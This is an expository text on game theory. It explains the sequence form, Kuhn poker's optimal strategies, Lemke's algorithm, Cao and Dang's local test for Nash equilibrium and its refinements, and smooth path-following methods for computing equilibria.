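I. V. Romanovskii published an equivalent result in 1962, but English-speaking researchers long overlooked it. Romanovskii converted the game tree into a constrained matrix game, in which linear constraints restrict the players' choices. Abraham Charnes had studied games of this type in 1953. According to von Stengel, Selten also defined strategies by sequences in 1988 to use their linearity, but not for computation.

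In their 1992 polynomial-time method, Koller and Megiddo independently used sequence weights for one player but kept pure strategies for the other, so their program had few variables but possibly exponentially many inequalities. They solved it with the ellipsoid method, which doesn't need the full list of inequalities if a subroutine can find one that the current solution violates. A best-response calculation on the tree finds such an inequality. Von Stengel (1996), in *Efficient Computation of Behavior Strategies*, used sequences for both players, which made the program small enough to write out in full.

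### Kuhn poker

In Kuhn poker, each player puts one dollar into the pot before the deal. If both players check, the player with the higher card wins one dollar from the other. If one player bets and the other calls, the player with the higher card wins two dollars. A player who folds loses one dollar.

Each player has six information sets with two actions each, so each has 1 + 6 × 2 = 13 sequences. The tree has 30 endings because the betting can go five ways after each of the six deals. Each ending corresponds to a different pair of sequences, so the 13-by-13 payoff matrix has 30 nonzero entries. By comparison, the reduced normal form has 27 × 64 = 1,728 cells. The combined linear program has 20 variables, 13 inequalities and 7 equations, not counting the nonnegativity constraints on the weights.

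The difference grows quickly with the size of the deck. With thirteen cards, each player has 53 sequences and the matrix has 780 nonzero entries, while the reduced normal form has more than a million plans for each player.

Player 1 has infinitely many optimal strategies, which depend on one number α between 0 and 1/3. The table shows their realization weights.

| Player 1's card | Bet | Check, then fold to a bet | Check, then call a bet |
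|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | α | 1 − α | 0 |
| Queen | 0 | 2/3 − α | 1/3 + α |
| King | 3α | 0 | 1 − 3α |

Player 2 has only one optimal strategy. With a king, player 2 always bets after a check and always calls a bet. With a queen, player 2 checks after a check and calls a bet with probability 1/3. With a jack, player 2 bets after a check with probability 1/3 and always folds to a bet.

Player 1 bluffs with a jack one third as often as they bet with a king, which makes player 2 indifferent between calling and folding with a queen. If player 2 folds, they lose one dollar against either card, for a weighted total of −α − 3α = −4α. If they call, they win two dollars from a jack and lose two to a king, for a total of 2α − 6α = −4α.

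The dual values confirm player 2's strategy. The following table shows what each opening action is worth to player 1 against that strategy, weighted by the probability of the deal.

| Player 1's card | Value of betting | Value of checking | Value of the information set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | −1/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| Queen | −1/6 | −1/9 | −1/9 |
| King | 7/18 | 7/18 | 7/18 |

With a queen, for example, checking wins one dollar if player 2 has a jack and also checks, which contributes 1/6 × 2/3 = 1/9. Otherwise, player 1 faces a bet from a jack with probability 1/18 or from a king with probability 1/6. Folding loses one dollar in both cases, while calling wins two dollars from a jack and loses two to a king. This later decision is worth −2/9 either way, so checking is worth 1/9 − 2/9 = −1/9. Betting would win one dollar from a jack and lose two to a king, for a value of −1/6.

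The three information sets at the start are parallel, so the program adds their values:

U₀ = −1/3 − 1/9 + 7/18 = −1/18

Player 1 loses about 5.6 cents per game on average, even with the best play. Kuhn's *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* attributes this disadvantage to having to act first.

Kuhn found these strategies by hand from the normal form. He eliminated plans that were never better than some alternative, which reduced the table from 27 by 64 to 8 by 4. Player 1's optimal mixed strategies in this smaller table still formed a five-dimensional set, and all of them could be mixed from twelve basic strategies. When Kuhn translated them into probabilities of individual moves, they reduced to the one-parameter family above.

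### The complementarity problem for general-sum games

When the players' payoffs are not opposite, player 2 no longer wants to minimize player 1's payoff, so a single linear program isn't enough. Each player's plan must instead be a best response to the other's. Linear programming provides a test for this called complementary slackness. For each sequence, the slack is the difference between the two sides of its inequality in the dual. Plan w and values U are both optimal exactly when w is a realization plan, U satisfies the inequalities, and

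w(σ) × slack(σ) = 0 for every sequence σ

A sequence can have positive weight only if its last action is optimal. Imposing these conditions on both players produces a linear complementarity problem. Its equations and inequalities are all linear, and the only other requirement is that the weight or the slack in each pair be zero.

The example game becomes a two-player game if chance makes player 2's move and chooses R with probability 5/8. Let V be the value of player 3's information set. The weight of Y is still y, so N has weight 1 − y.

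| Sequence | Inequality |
|---|---|
| A | U₁ ≥ 3/8 + U₂ |
| B | U₁ ≥ 3y |
| Aa | U₂ ≥ 5/4 |
| Ab | U₂ ≥ (5/2)y |
| N | V ≥ (25/8)w(Ab) |
| Y | V ≥ 3w(B) |

One solution has w(Ab) = 24/49, w(B) = 25/49 and y = 3/4, with U₁ = 9/4, U₂ = 15/8 and V = 75/49. The inequality for Aa has a slack of 5/8, so this sequence must have zero weight. The other inequalities all hold with equality. These values of w and y give the strategies that players 1 and 3 use in the original game when all three players randomize.

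If we knew which weights were zero and which inequalities held with equality, we could find an equilibrium just by solving linear equations and checking signs. But the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of sequences, so an algorithm needs a way to move between them.

### Lemke's algorithm

Lemke published a general method for linear complementarity problems in 1965, and Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel applied it to the sequence form in 1996. The Lemke–Howson algorithm doesn't carry over directly because it begins by dropping the complementarity condition for one pure strategy, and in the sequence form a pure strategy usually involves several sequences.

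Lemke's algorithm adds an extra variable z₀ to the system, with a positive coefficient in each condition. When z₀ is large enough, the modified system has an obvious solution. The algorithm then works toward z₀ = 0, where the solution also solves the original problem:

1. Lower z₀ until some variable, either a weight or a slack, reaches zero.
2. Raise the other member of that variable's pair from zero. The linear equations determine how all the remaining variables, including z₀, must change.
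3. Stop when another variable reaches zero. If it is z₀, the current solution is an equilibrium. Otherwise, return to step 2 with the partner of the new variable.

Each exchange is a pivoting step. The rule determines which variable to raise next, and with a suitable rule for ties, the algorithm never returns to an earlier combination. In some complementarity problems, the path continues forever in one direction without reaching a solution. Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel gave a technical proof that this can't happen in the sequence form when all the coefficients of z₀ are 1.

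Von Stengel and colleagues later chose the coefficients to make the path easier to interpret. Their version begins with an arbitrary pair of strategies. At each point on the path, z₀ is the weight on this starting pair, and the remaining weight, 1 − z₀, is on best responses to the opponent's current mixture.

In the two-player version of the example, suppose the path starts with player 1 choosing B and player 3 choosing N. Player 1's best response to N is Aa, and player 3's best response to B is Y.

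1. As z₀ falls from 1 to 1/2, player 1 moves from B toward Aa and player 3 moves from N toward Y. When the probability of Y reaches 1/2, Ab becomes as good as Aa for player 1.
2. With z₀ staying at 1/2, player 1 moves weight from Aa to Ab. When w(Ab) reaches 12/25, N becomes as good as Y for player 3.
3. Player 3 now includes N in the best response, which keeps the probability of Y at 1/2 while z₀ falls to 0. The weights of B and Ab shrink to zero along with z₀.

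The path ends with player 1 choosing A and a, and player 3 planning to choose each action with probability 1/2. This is an equilibrium because player 1 earns 13/8 from Aa or Ab and only 3/2 from B, and player 3 never moves. If the path instead starts with B and Y, the strategies don't change, because they are already an equilibrium when r = 5/8. Trying several starting points can therefore reveal several equilibria.

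Each pivoting step takes time polynomial in the size of the tree, but the number of steps can grow exponentially in specially constructed games. In experiments by von Stengel and colleagues on random games, the number of steps was about the same as the number of rows in the system. Linear programming solves zero-sum games in polynomial time even in the worst case, but no such guarantee is known for general-sum games.

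### Three or more players

With three players, each player's best response to fixed opponents is still a linear program. The difficulty arises when all the plans are unknown, because a player's payoff then contains products of the other players' weights. In the full example game, the inequality for Ab is

U₂ ≥ 4ry

where r is player 2's weight on R and y is player 3's weight on Y. Letting chance choose R with probability 5/8 made this inequality linear. If r is a variable, it is quadratic. In general, the conditions for n players contain polynomials of degree up to n − 1, so the pivoting steps of Lemke's algorithm, which rely on linear equations, no longer apply. The exact answer may also be less simple. A two-player game with rational payoffs always has an equilibrium with rational weights, but some three-player games have only irrational equilibria. Requiring the payoffs to add up to zero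 doesn't remove the products.

These polynomial systems quickly become hard to solve. *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) reports that an exact method based on the nonlinear complementarity conditions at first failed to solve three-player Kuhn poker, which normally uses four cards. An improved implementation solved it in 1.1 seconds but couldn't solve the five-card version in eight hours.

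The sequence form remains useful in such games because it keeps the strategy sets and best responses small. The descent method in the same paper changes realization plans in small steps to reduce what players could gain by deviating. It finds each best response with a linear program and moves the weights to the nearest valid realization plan after every step. Other methods, including the one in *Two Sequence-Form Interior-Point Differentiable Path-Following Method to Compute Nash Equilibria* (2026), follow smooth paths through realization plans for any number of players.

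### What a realization plan leaves open

One of Cao and Dang's several objections to the sequence form is that a realization plan has less practical meaning than a behavioral strategy, which directly specifies what to do at each decision. The difference matters little where the weights are positive, because a single division recovers each behavioral probability.

A more serious objection is that one realization plan can correspond to infinitely many behavioral strategies. In the example game, a plan that always opens with B leaves z undetermined. The same problem occurs in Kuhn poker at α = 1/3, where player 1 always bets with a king, so the weights don't determine whether player 1 should call or fold after checking a king and facing a bet. *AlphaExploitem* (2026), which tests a poker program against this strategy, has player 1 call in that situation.

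The gap is harmless for Nash equilibrium because a player's own moves rule out these decisions no matter what the others do, so one can fill in any probabilities without changing anyone's payoff or incentive to deviate. Miltersen and Sørensen (2007), in *Computing a quasi-perfect equilibrium of a two-player game*, make the same point but note that sequential equilibrium requires sensible behavior at every information set. They therefore require a small positive weight on every sequence, compute the move probabilities, and only then let the minimum weights shrink to zero.

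Even where the realization plan specifies a move, the Nash condition allows some unreasonable behavior. Miltersen and Sørensen illustrate this with a game called Guess-the-Ace. A dealer shuffles a deck of 52 cards. Player 1 can end the game with no payments, or offer player 2 $1,000 for correctly guessing whether the top card is the ace of spades. They solved the game with Gambit, a game theory program that uses the sequence form. In the equilibrium it found, player 1 ends the game, but player 2 would guess that the top card is the ace of spades if given the offer, which is wrong 51 times out of 52. Player 2's plan gives this guess a weight of 1. The guess can be part of a Nash equilibrium because player 1 never makes the offer.

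Such a strategy still guarantees the value of a zero-sum game, but it may not take advantage of an opponent's mistakes. Koller and Avi Pfeffer noticed this when they built an early solver based on the sequence form. If a player can guarantee a win of $1 and the opponent then makes a mistake that would let the player win $10,000, an optimal strategy may continue to play for the $1. This matters for a program meant to beat imperfect opponents, but not for finding the value of the game.

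Cao and Dang's last objection concerns the conditional expected payoff at an information set, which is the payoff a player can expect once play reaches it. The values in the linear program are already multiplied by the probability that chance and the other players allow play to reach the set, so recovering the conditional payoff requires dividing by that probability. In the example game, U₂ = 15/8 when r = 5/8 and y = 3/4, and dividing by r gives 3, player 1's expected payoff from b at the later decision.

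If player 2 always chooses L, then r = 0 and the division fails. The inequalities for a and b both become U₂ ≥ 0, even though b would earn 4 and a would earn 2 if player 3 chose Y. Solving for a Nash equilibrium doesn't require comparing a and b, because player 1's choice between them doesn't affect expected payoffs when player 2 always chooses L. But a method that evaluates decisions at every information set does require it. Cao and Dang therefore keep behavioral strategies and add beliefs that remain defined at information sets reached with probability zero.

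## A local test for Nash equilibrium with an auxiliary strategy

Cao and Dang developed a test for Nash equilibrium that compares actions at one information set at a time. In the agent normal form, profiles like B and a against R and Y pass such a test although they are not Nash equilibria, because player 1 gains only by changing two moves together. Cao and Dang avoid this by giving each player a second, auxiliary behavioral strategy, which specifies the best way to continue from every information set, including those that play never reaches. When players compare actions, they assume their own later moves will follow the auxiliary strategy.

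### Beliefs that leave out a player's own moves

Bayes' rule leaves a player's belief undefined at an information set that play never reaches. Etessami (2014), in *The complexity of computing a (quasi-)perfect equilibrium*, found that Constantinos Daskalakis, Alex Fabrikant and Christos Papadimitriou had overlooked this in a proof sketch, where they assumed that every behavioral strategy profile determines a distribution over the histories in each information set. They repaired the proof by calculating the distribution from the last point that all paths to the set share.

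Cao and Dang use self-independent beliefs, which leave out the player's own earlier moves. Let I be an information set of player i and h a history in I. Let Sᵢ(h) be the product of the probabilities of all moves along h by chance and the other players, and let Sᵢ(I) be the sum of Sᵢ(h) over the histories in I. A belief μ is self-independent if

Sᵢ(I) × μ(h) = Sᵢ(h) for every history h in I

If Sᵢ(I) is positive, this gives μ(h) = Sᵢ(h)/Sᵢ(I). If Sᵢ(I) is zero, the other players' moves prevent play from reaching I, and any distribution over the histories in I satisfies the equation.

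With perfect recall, self-independent beliefs agree with Bayes' rule at every information set I that play reaches with positive probability, because the player's own earlier moves contribute the same factor to the probability of every history in I.

The example game doesn't show the difference between the two kinds of belief, because its only information set with two histories belongs to player 3, who has no earlier moves. A second game in the paper does. With its moves relabeled, it works as follows:

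1. Player 1 stops, which earns player 1 a payoff of 5, or continues.
2. Player 2 stops, which gives player 1 a payoff of 7 and player 2 a payoff of 5, or continues.
3. Player 3 picks left or right.
4. Player 1 picks left or right without seeing player 3's pick. If the picks match, players 1, 2 and 3 earn 6, 9 and 6. Otherwise they all earn 0.

Suppose player 1 stops at the start, player 2 would continue, and player 3 would pick left with probability 0.7. Bayes' rule doesn't determine beliefs at player 1's last decision, but the self-independent belief that player 3 picked left is 0.7. The belief stays at 0.7 even if player 2 would continue only occasionally. If player 2 would never continue, player 1 can hold any belief.

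### The three conditions

Let β be the actual strategy profile and β̃ the auxiliary one. For an action c at an information set I, let V_I(c) be the expected payoff to the player who moves there, once play has reached I. The calculation uses the player's belief μ and assumes that the player takes c and then follows β̃, while everyone else follows β. The profile β is a Nash equilibrium if and only if some β̃ and μ satisfy three conditions:

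1. At every information set that play under β reaches with positive probability, β uses only actions with the highest V_I(c).
2. At every information set, β̃ uses only actions with the highest V_I(c).
3. The beliefs μ are self-independent.

Each condition is linear in the probabilities at one information set. With perfect recall, no path visits I twice, so V_I(c) doesn't depend on the player's own probabilities at I. With everything else fixed, the player's expected payoff there is therefore linear in those probabilities. It is the sum of β_I(c)V_I(c) over the available actions, where β_I(c) is the probability of c, and it is maximized by the best actions and all mixtures of them. The same holds for β̃, and the equations for the beliefs at I are linear in those beliefs. Cao and Dang call the first two conditions local sequential rationality, in contrast to the global rationality of Nash's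 definition.

In the example game, let z̃ be the probability of b in player 1's auxiliary strategy, and let m again be player 3's belief that play came through b.

| Decision | Value of one action | Value of the other |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1, opening | A: (1 − r) + r[2(1 − z̃) + 4z̃y] | B: 3y |
| Player 1, later move | a: 2 | b: 4y |
| Player 2 | L: 3 | R: 4zy |
| Player 3 | N: 5m | Y: 3(1 − m) |

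The value of A contains z̃, while the value of R contains z. Player 1 looks ahead to their own best continuation, but player 2 responds to what player 1 would actually do.

The profile with B, a, R and Y has y = 1, so b is worth 4 and a is worth 2, and condition 2 requires z̃ = 1. A is then worth 4 and B is worth 3, so player 1's use of B violates condition 1. In the agent normal form, A's value depends on the actual z = 0, so A is worth only 2 and the profile passes.

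If player 2 chooses R with probability 1/2, A is worth 1/2 + 1/2 × 4 = 5/2, and B is the better opening. The profile passes the test even though player 1 still plans a, because play never reaches the later decision and condition 1 doesn't restrict z there. The auxiliary strategy has z̃ = 1, while the actual strategy has z = 0. Because the two can differ in this way, the test finds all Nash equilibria, not only those with sensible plans at unreached points.

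The matching game shows why the beliefs must be self-independent. Suppose player 1 stops, player 2 would continue, and player 3 would always pick left. This is not a Nash equilibrium, because player 1 could continue, pick left and earn 6 instead of 5. If the test required only Bayes' rule, player 1 could believe that player 3 had picked right. The auxiliary strategy would then have player 1 pick right too, continuing would be worth 0, and stopping would pass the test. Self-independence requires player 1 to believe that player 3 picked left.

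### Why the test is equivalent to Nash equilibrium

Suppose first that β, β̃ and μ satisfy the three conditions. The proof works backward through player i's information sets to show that β̃ is an optimal continuation at every set with positive Sᵢ(I). Let v(I) be the player's expected payoff at I from following β̃. At the player's last information sets, no later moves remain, so condition 2 makes β̃ optimal immediately. At an earlier set,

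V_I(c) = E_I(c) + Σ_J [Sᵢ(J)/Sᵢ(I)] × v(J)

E_I(c) is the contribution of endings that follow c without another decision by player i. The sum runs over the player's next information sets J after c. Each ratio is the probability that moves by chance and the other players take play from I to J after player i chooses c.

This formula depends on perfect recall, which guarantees that every history in J passes through I and c. Perfect recall also ensures that no later information set follows two different actions at I, so the player can optimize the continuation after each action separately. If β̃ is optimal at every J with a positive ratio, changing later moves can't increase V_I(c). Under Condition 2, β̃ then takes the best action at I, so it is optimal there too.

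The next step shows that β earns as much as β̃. At a set that play reaches, conditions 1 and 2 use the same values V_I(c), so both strategies choose only among the best actions. Working backward, one can replace β̃ with β at these sets without changing the player's payoff. The remaining sets don't affect the payoff, because play under β never reaches them. At the player's first information sets, β thus earns the highest payoff any strategy could. So β is a best response for every player, which makes it a Nash equilibrium.

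For the other direction, start with a Nash equilibrium β and any self-independent beliefs. Let β̃ equal β at every information set that play reaches. At the other sets, choose a best action at each one, working backward. If play can't reach one of a player's sets, it can't reach that player's later sets either, so this calculation never depends on the choices at reached sets.

Condition 3 holds by assumption, and condition 2 holds at the unreached sets by construction. If either of the first two conditions failed at a reached set, β would use an action there with a lower value than another available action. The player could switch to the better action and follow β̃ afterward. This would raise the player's payoff in the whole game because play reaches the set with positive probability, which is impossible in a Nash equilibrium. This step uses perfect recall again, because the player must be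 able to follow the new continuation without changing what they do after other actions.

### All equilibria of the example game

The three conditions are enough to find every equilibrium of the example game by hand. Cao and Dang split the problem into cases according to which action player 3 prefers. Player 3's expected payoff is 5xrz from N and 3(1 − x) from Y, before dividing by the probability of reaching player 3's information set.

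If N is strictly better, then y = 0, and x, r and z must all be positive. Then R is worth 0 to player 2 and L is worth 3. Play reaches player 2, so condition 1 requires r = 0, which contradicts r > 0.

If Y is strictly better, then y = 1 and x is less than 1. The auxiliary strategy chooses b, so A is worth 1 + 3r and B is worth 3. Player 1 uses B, so 1 + 3r is at most 3 and r is at most 2/3. If player 1 also used A, r would have to be 2/3. Play would then reach the later decision, so z would have to be 1. R would be worth 4 to player 2, who would choose it with probability 1 instead of 2/3. Player 1 therefore always plays B, which gives the first family, with x = 0, y = 1, r at most 2/3 and any z.

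The remaining possibility is that player 3 is indifferent, so 5xrz = 3(1 − x). This requires x to be positive, so play reaches player 2, and A must be worth at least as much to player 1 as B. There are three possibilities for player 2:

- If L is strictly better, then r = 0. Player 3's indifference condition gives x = 1. A is worth 1 and B is worth 3y, so y can be at most 1/3. R is then worth at most 4/3, so L is indeed better. This gives the second family, again with any z.
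- If R is strictly better, then r = 1 and 4zy is greater than 3, so y is above 3/4. The auxiliary strategy chooses b, and A is worth 4y, more than the 3y from B. Player 1 therefore has x = 1. Player 3's condition becomes 5z = 0, which contradicts 4zy > 3.
- If L and R are equally good, then 4zy = 3, so y is at least 3/4. If r were 0, A would be worth only 1, less than B. So r is positive, play reaches player 1's later decision, and b is the better action there. This gives z = 1 and y = 3/4.

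In the last case, player 3's condition is 5xr = 3(1 − x), so x must be less than 1 and player 1 must be indifferent between A and B. This indifference requires (1 − r) + 3r = 9/4, so r = 5/8. Substituting r into player 3's condition gives x = 24/49, which completes the third type of equilibrium.

The auxiliary strategy is uniquely determined in all three types. It chooses b with B and Y and in the randomized equilibrium, and a with A and L.

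This method works well for games with a few information sets, but larger games have too many combinations of best actions to check by hand and need a numerical method.

### A direct existence proof

The three conditions also allow a proof that every finite game with perfect recall has a Nash equilibrium. Cao and Dang define a map that takes a triple (β, β̃, μ) and, at each information set, returns three sets:

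- For the actual strategy, the map returns all mixtures of the best actions. If play under β doesn't reach the information set, it returns every distribution over the actions.
- For the auxiliary strategy, the map returns all mixtures of the best actions.
- For the beliefs, the map returns the self-independent belief, or every possible belief if Sᵢ(I) = 0.

Each returned set is convex. The map has a closed graph because when a probability falls to zero, the set of allowed choices can only grow in the limit. Kakutani's theorem therefore gives a triple that belongs to its own image. This triple satisfies the three conditions, so its β is a Nash equilibrium.

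The auxiliary strategy removes the obstacle that the L-shaped set of best responses created at r = 5/8 and y = 3/4. At these values, b is better than a, so the map returns z̃ = 1. Given z̃ = 1, A and B are both worth 9/4, so the map returns every x between 0 and 1. For z, it returns only 1 if x is positive, and every value between 0 and 1 if x = 0. All these sets are convex. The L-shaped set is now the set of pairs (x, z) that belong to their own images, and Kakutani's theorem doesn't require that set to be convex.

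The usual existence proof uses the normal form, but there were already at least two ways to avoid it, contrary to Cao and Dang's claim that earlier proofs had to use it.

The proof from the sequence form applies Kakutani's theorem to realization plans. *A Continuation Method for Nash Equilibria in Structured Games* (2011) describes the valid plans as a convex polytope, a bounded region with flat sides. *Polytope-form games and Index/Degree Theories for Extensive-form games* (2022) uses the same kind of polytope to study the degree of equilibria, an integer that helps show whether equilibria survive small changes in the payoffs. It also calculates the degree from the game tree, without the normal form.

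The other route uses perturbed games, which Selten introduced in 1975 to define perfect equilibrium. The argument has four steps:

1. Require every player to choose every action with at least a small probability ε. Play then reaches every information set.
2. Let a separate agent choose the probabilities at each information set. As in the agent normal form, Kakutani's theorem gives an equilibrium among the agents.
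3. Work backward through each player's information sets. Since play reaches all of them, each agent must choose well given the later moves. With perfect recall, no player can then gain by changing several sets at once, as long as every action keeps its minimum probability.
4. Let ε shrink to zero. The strategy profiles stay within a closed and bounded set, so some sequence of them converges. Payoffs are continuous, so the limit is a Nash equilibrium of the original game.

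In the example game, this rules out the profile (B, a, R, Y) as a limit. If player 1 must sometimes choose A and player 2 usually answers R, play sometimes reaches player 1's later decision. Player 1's agent there prefers b because player 3 usually chooses Y. The agent at the root then expects a payoff close to 4 from A and switches to it.

Etessami made this argument more direct by constructing, for each positive ε, a continuous function on behavioral strategy profiles. Its fixed points, the profiles it leaves unchanged, are ε-perfect equilibria. In an ε-perfect equilibrium, every action has positive probability, but an action that isn't best at its information set has probability at most ε. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists, and letting ε shrink to zero gives a perfect equilibrium, which is also a Nash equilibrium. The function consists of additions, multiplications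 and maximums, and its description is polynomial in the size of the game. The construction uses the idea of separate agents but doesn't require their payoff table, which would be exponentially large.

One could already prove without the normal form that an equilibrium exists. Cao and Dang's proof is new because it applies Kakutani's theorem to behavioral strategies without perturbing the game.

Etessami's work also weakens Cao and Dang's related claim that, to their knowledge, no general method for computing equilibria with any number of players had avoided both the normal form and the sequence form. Etessami had proposed applying Scarf's algorithm, an older way to approximate fixed points, to functions that make no explicit use of either form. However, Etessami did not implement or test this idea, while Cao and Dang programmed their method and ran it on random games.

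### The polynomial system

Cao and Dang turn the conditions into a system of polynomial equations and inequalities. Let P(I) be the probability that play under β reaches I. Each information set has unknowns ζ_I and ζ̃_I for the values of its best actions, and each action has unknowns λ_I(c) and λ̃_I(c) for how far it falls short of the best. The main equations are

P(I)V_I(c) + λ_I(c) = ζ_I and β_I(c)λ_I(c) = 0

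V_I(c) + λ̃_I(c) = ζ̃_I and β̃_I(c)λ̃_I(c) = 0

Sᵢ(I)μ(h) = Sᵢ(h)

At each information set, the probabilities must also add up to 1, as must the beliefs, and no probability, belief or shortfall can be negative. The equations that set products to zero ensure that a strategy uses an action only if its shortfall is zero. At an unreached set, P(I) = 0 makes every action equally good in the first line, so the equations don't restrict β there.

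For player 1's later decision in the example game, the auxiliary equations are 2 + λ̃(a) = ζ̃ and 4y + λ̃(b) = ζ̃. If y = 1, the best value is ζ̃ = 4. Action a then falls short by λ̃(a) = 2, so the auxiliary strategy must play it with probability zero.

When β is fixed, solving the auxiliary equations from the last information sets to the first is the same backward calculation that finds a best response. The system still includes this calculation, but treats its results as unknowns and solves for them together with β. For example, it replaces max(2, 4y), the value of player 1's later decision, with the polynomial 2(1 − z̃) + 4z̃y and separate conditions that determine z̃.

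The local test requires a larger system because it doubles the number of strategy variables and adds beliefs, best values and shortfalls. In the example game, the system has 45 unknowns, consisting of 16 strategy probabilities, 16 shortfalls, 8 best values and 5 beliefs. The corresponding conditions in the sequence form have only 20 unknowns, consisting of 8 weights, 8 slacks and 4 values of information sets.

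The polynomials can also have a higher degree. V_I(c) contains products of all the move probabilities that follow c, so its degree can grow with the length of the game. In the sequence form, the degree depends only on the number of players. The new system generally isn't linear even with two players, so Lemke's algorithm can't be used to solve it.

For Nash equilibrium alone, the sequence form also gives a local test without an auxiliary strategy or beliefs. Its values U₁ and U₂ for player 1's two decisions must satisfy

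U₂ ≥ 2r and U₂ ≥ 4ry

U₁ ≥ (1 − r) + U₂ and U₁ ≥ 3y

If player 1 uses a sequence, the corresponding inequality must hold with equality. Against R and Y, U₂ must be at least 4, so U₁ must also be at least 4. But player 1 can use B only if U₁ = 3, so this test also rejects B and a. At the root, player 1 needs to know only the value of the later decision, so that value can replace the auxiliary strategy.

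The auxiliary strategy specifies what a player should do at unreached information sets, and the beliefs define conditional payoffs there. Both are useful for equilibrium refinements, which restrict behavior at those sets.

### Subgame perfect and semi-sequential equilibrium

To test for subgame perfect equilibrium, Cao and Dang calculate probabilities from the start of the smallest subgame that contains the information set, instead of from the root. A decision then counts as reached if play from the start of that subgame would arrive there, and beliefs depend only on moves within the subgame.

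In the matching game, suppose player 1 stops at the start, player 2 would continue, player 3 would pick left or right with equal probability, and player 1 would pick left. This is a Nash equilibrium, because continuing would earn player 1 only 3 on average. It isn't subgame perfect, because player 3's best response to player 1's plan is always to pick left.

The new conditions leave three equilibria. In two of them, players 1 and 2 continue and the final picks are either both left or both right. In the third, players 1 and 3 would randomize equally, so player 2 expects 9/2 from continuing and stops for 5. Player 1 continues at the start because this earns 7.

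A different restriction requires the actual and auxiliary strategies to be equal. Cao and Dang call the result a semi-sequential equilibrium. Every player must then choose a best action at every information set, including unreached ones, given self-independent beliefs and the moves the player would actually make later.

This removes all the equilibria with B and Y in the example game, because player 1 must now plan b and player 2 must plan R, which makes A the better opening. The equilibria with A and L remain if player 1 plans a. Player 3 can still choose Y with any probability up to 1/3, because the other players' moves prevent play from reaching player 3's information set and so leave the belief m free. The equilibrium in which all three players randomize also remains.

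Cao and Dang illustrate the concept with a game from the textbook by Mas-Colell, Whinston and Green. Player 1 decides whether to enter. After entry, player 1 plays hard or soft, and player 2 does the same without seeing player 1's choice. In one Nash equilibrium, player 1 enters and both play soft. In the others, player 1 stays out because player 2 would play hard with probability at least 3/5. Player 1's plan for play after entry can then be anything, since it is never used.

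Soft is always the better choice for player 1 after entering, so semi-sequential equilibrium excludes every plan with a positive probability of hard. But it still allows an equilibrium in which player 1 stays out. Player 1's decision keeps player 2's information set from being reached, so player 2 can believe anything about what player 1 did after entering. If player 2 believes that hard has a probability above 2/3, responding hard is best, even though player 1's plan is soft. This equilibrium isn't even subgame perfect, because the game after entry is a subgame in which player 2 should respond to soft with soft.

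Cao and Dang therefore also combine the two restrictions. In a game from a textbook by Giacomo Bonanno, infinitely many subgame perfect equilibria differ only in the choice at one information set. Also requiring the actual and auxiliary strategies to be equal leaves one of them.

### Comparison with sequential equilibrium

Sequential equilibrium restricts beliefs more strongly. Kreps and Wilson defined it for an assessment, which consists of a behavioral strategy profile and a system of beliefs. The assessment must satisfy two requirements:

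- Sequential rationality requires that no player can gain at any information set by changing their strategy from that point on, given their belief.
- Consistency requires the beliefs to be limits of those that Bayes' rule gives along some sequence of profiles that use every action and converge to the equilibrium strategies.

In the entry game, suppose player 1 plans to stay out and would play soft after entering. In a sequence of profiles that converges to this plan, player 1 enters with a small probability and, after entering, plays hard with a probability that also shrinks to zero. If player 1 enters, player 2 must therefore believe that player 1 played soft, and should respond with soft. Player 1 then prefers to enter, so only the equilibrium with entry is sequential.

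Every sequential equilibrium is semi-sequential. When every action has positive probability, a player's own earlier moves cancel out of Bayes' rule, so the resulting beliefs are self-independent, and they remain so in the limit. The entry game shows that the converse is false.

Semi-sequential equilibrium also allows a player to change their beliefs about what happened without learning anything. Suppose the other players' moves rule out an information set with two histories. The player who moves there may be certain that the first history occurred. After acting and reaching a new information set, they may be certain that the second occurred, even if nothing else has happened. Both beliefs are self-independent because Sᵢ is zero at both sets. Consistency rules this out because it requires both beliefs to come from the same sequence of profiles.

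Consistency is harder to use in calculations because it requires finding a suitable sequence. *A Characterization of Sequential Equilibrium through ε-Perfect γ-Sequential Equilibrium* (2025) points out that the original definition gives no explicit guidance on constructing one. The paper distinguishes global from local sequential rationality and bases its characterization on the local version.

However, the weaker concept doesn't make the problem easier in the worst case. Etessami proved that, in games with three or more players, approximating a sequential equilibrium to a given precision is in the same complexity class as approximating a Nash equilibrium, and that both problems are among the hardest in that class. Semi-sequential equilibrium lies between these two concepts, so approximating it is equally hard, up to a polynomial factor.

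The auxiliary strategy is better suited to weak sequential rationality, an intermediate concept that Philip Reny introduced in 1992. It requires players to choose optimally at every information set that their own earlier moves don't rule out. *A Characterization of Reny's Weakly Sequentially Rational Equilibrium* (2025) extends the auxiliary strategy and local conditions to this concept. In the example game, a player 1 who opens with B can still plan any z, but player 2 must choose the better of L and R against that plan. The equilibria with B, L and Y therefore satisfy weak sequential rationality if z is at most 3/4, although none of them is sequential.

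## Following a smooth path to an equilibrium

The local test turns the search for an equilibrium into a system of polynomial equations, as does the sequence form for games with three or more players. Path following solves such a system by starting from a game with an obvious equilibrium, gradually changing it into the game of interest, and tracking the equilibrium along the way. Lemke's algorithm does this for two players along a path of straight segments. With more players the path curves, and most recent methods use calculus to follow it.

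*Characterization and Computation of Normal-Form Proper Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (Hou, Cao and Dang, 2026) traces how these methods developed. Joachim Rosenmüller and Robert Wilson extended the Lemke–Howson algorithm to any number of players in 1971, but their work gave little guidance for practical computation. Later methods divided the strategy space into many small cells and moved from cell to cell, which was often slow on large problems. Smooth methods, such as one that Herings and Peeters published in 2001, take longer steps along a curve.

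### The five steps

The general recipe that Cao and Dang follow has five steps:

1. Build an artificial game that depends on a number t. At t = 0, it is the game of interest.
2. Choose the artificial game so that it has a single, known equilibrium at t = 1.
3. Write down the conditions for every player to be choosing optimally. These are equations in the strategies and t.
4. Show that the solutions include a smooth path from the known equilibrium at t = 1 to an equilibrium at t = 0.
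5. Trace the path numerically. A predictor step moves a short distance in the path's current direction, and a corrector step uses Newton's method to return to the path.

### A decision with one player

Suppose a player chooses between an action that pays 1 and an action that pays 0, and let p be the probability of the better action. In the artificial game, the player maximizes

(1 − t)p + t × [½ ln p + ½ ln(1 − p)]

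The logarithms form a barrier that falls without limit as p approaches 0 or 1, so the player uses both actions as long as t is positive. At t = 1 only the barrier remains, and its maximum is at p = 1/2. Different coefficients in place of the two halves would give a different starting point.

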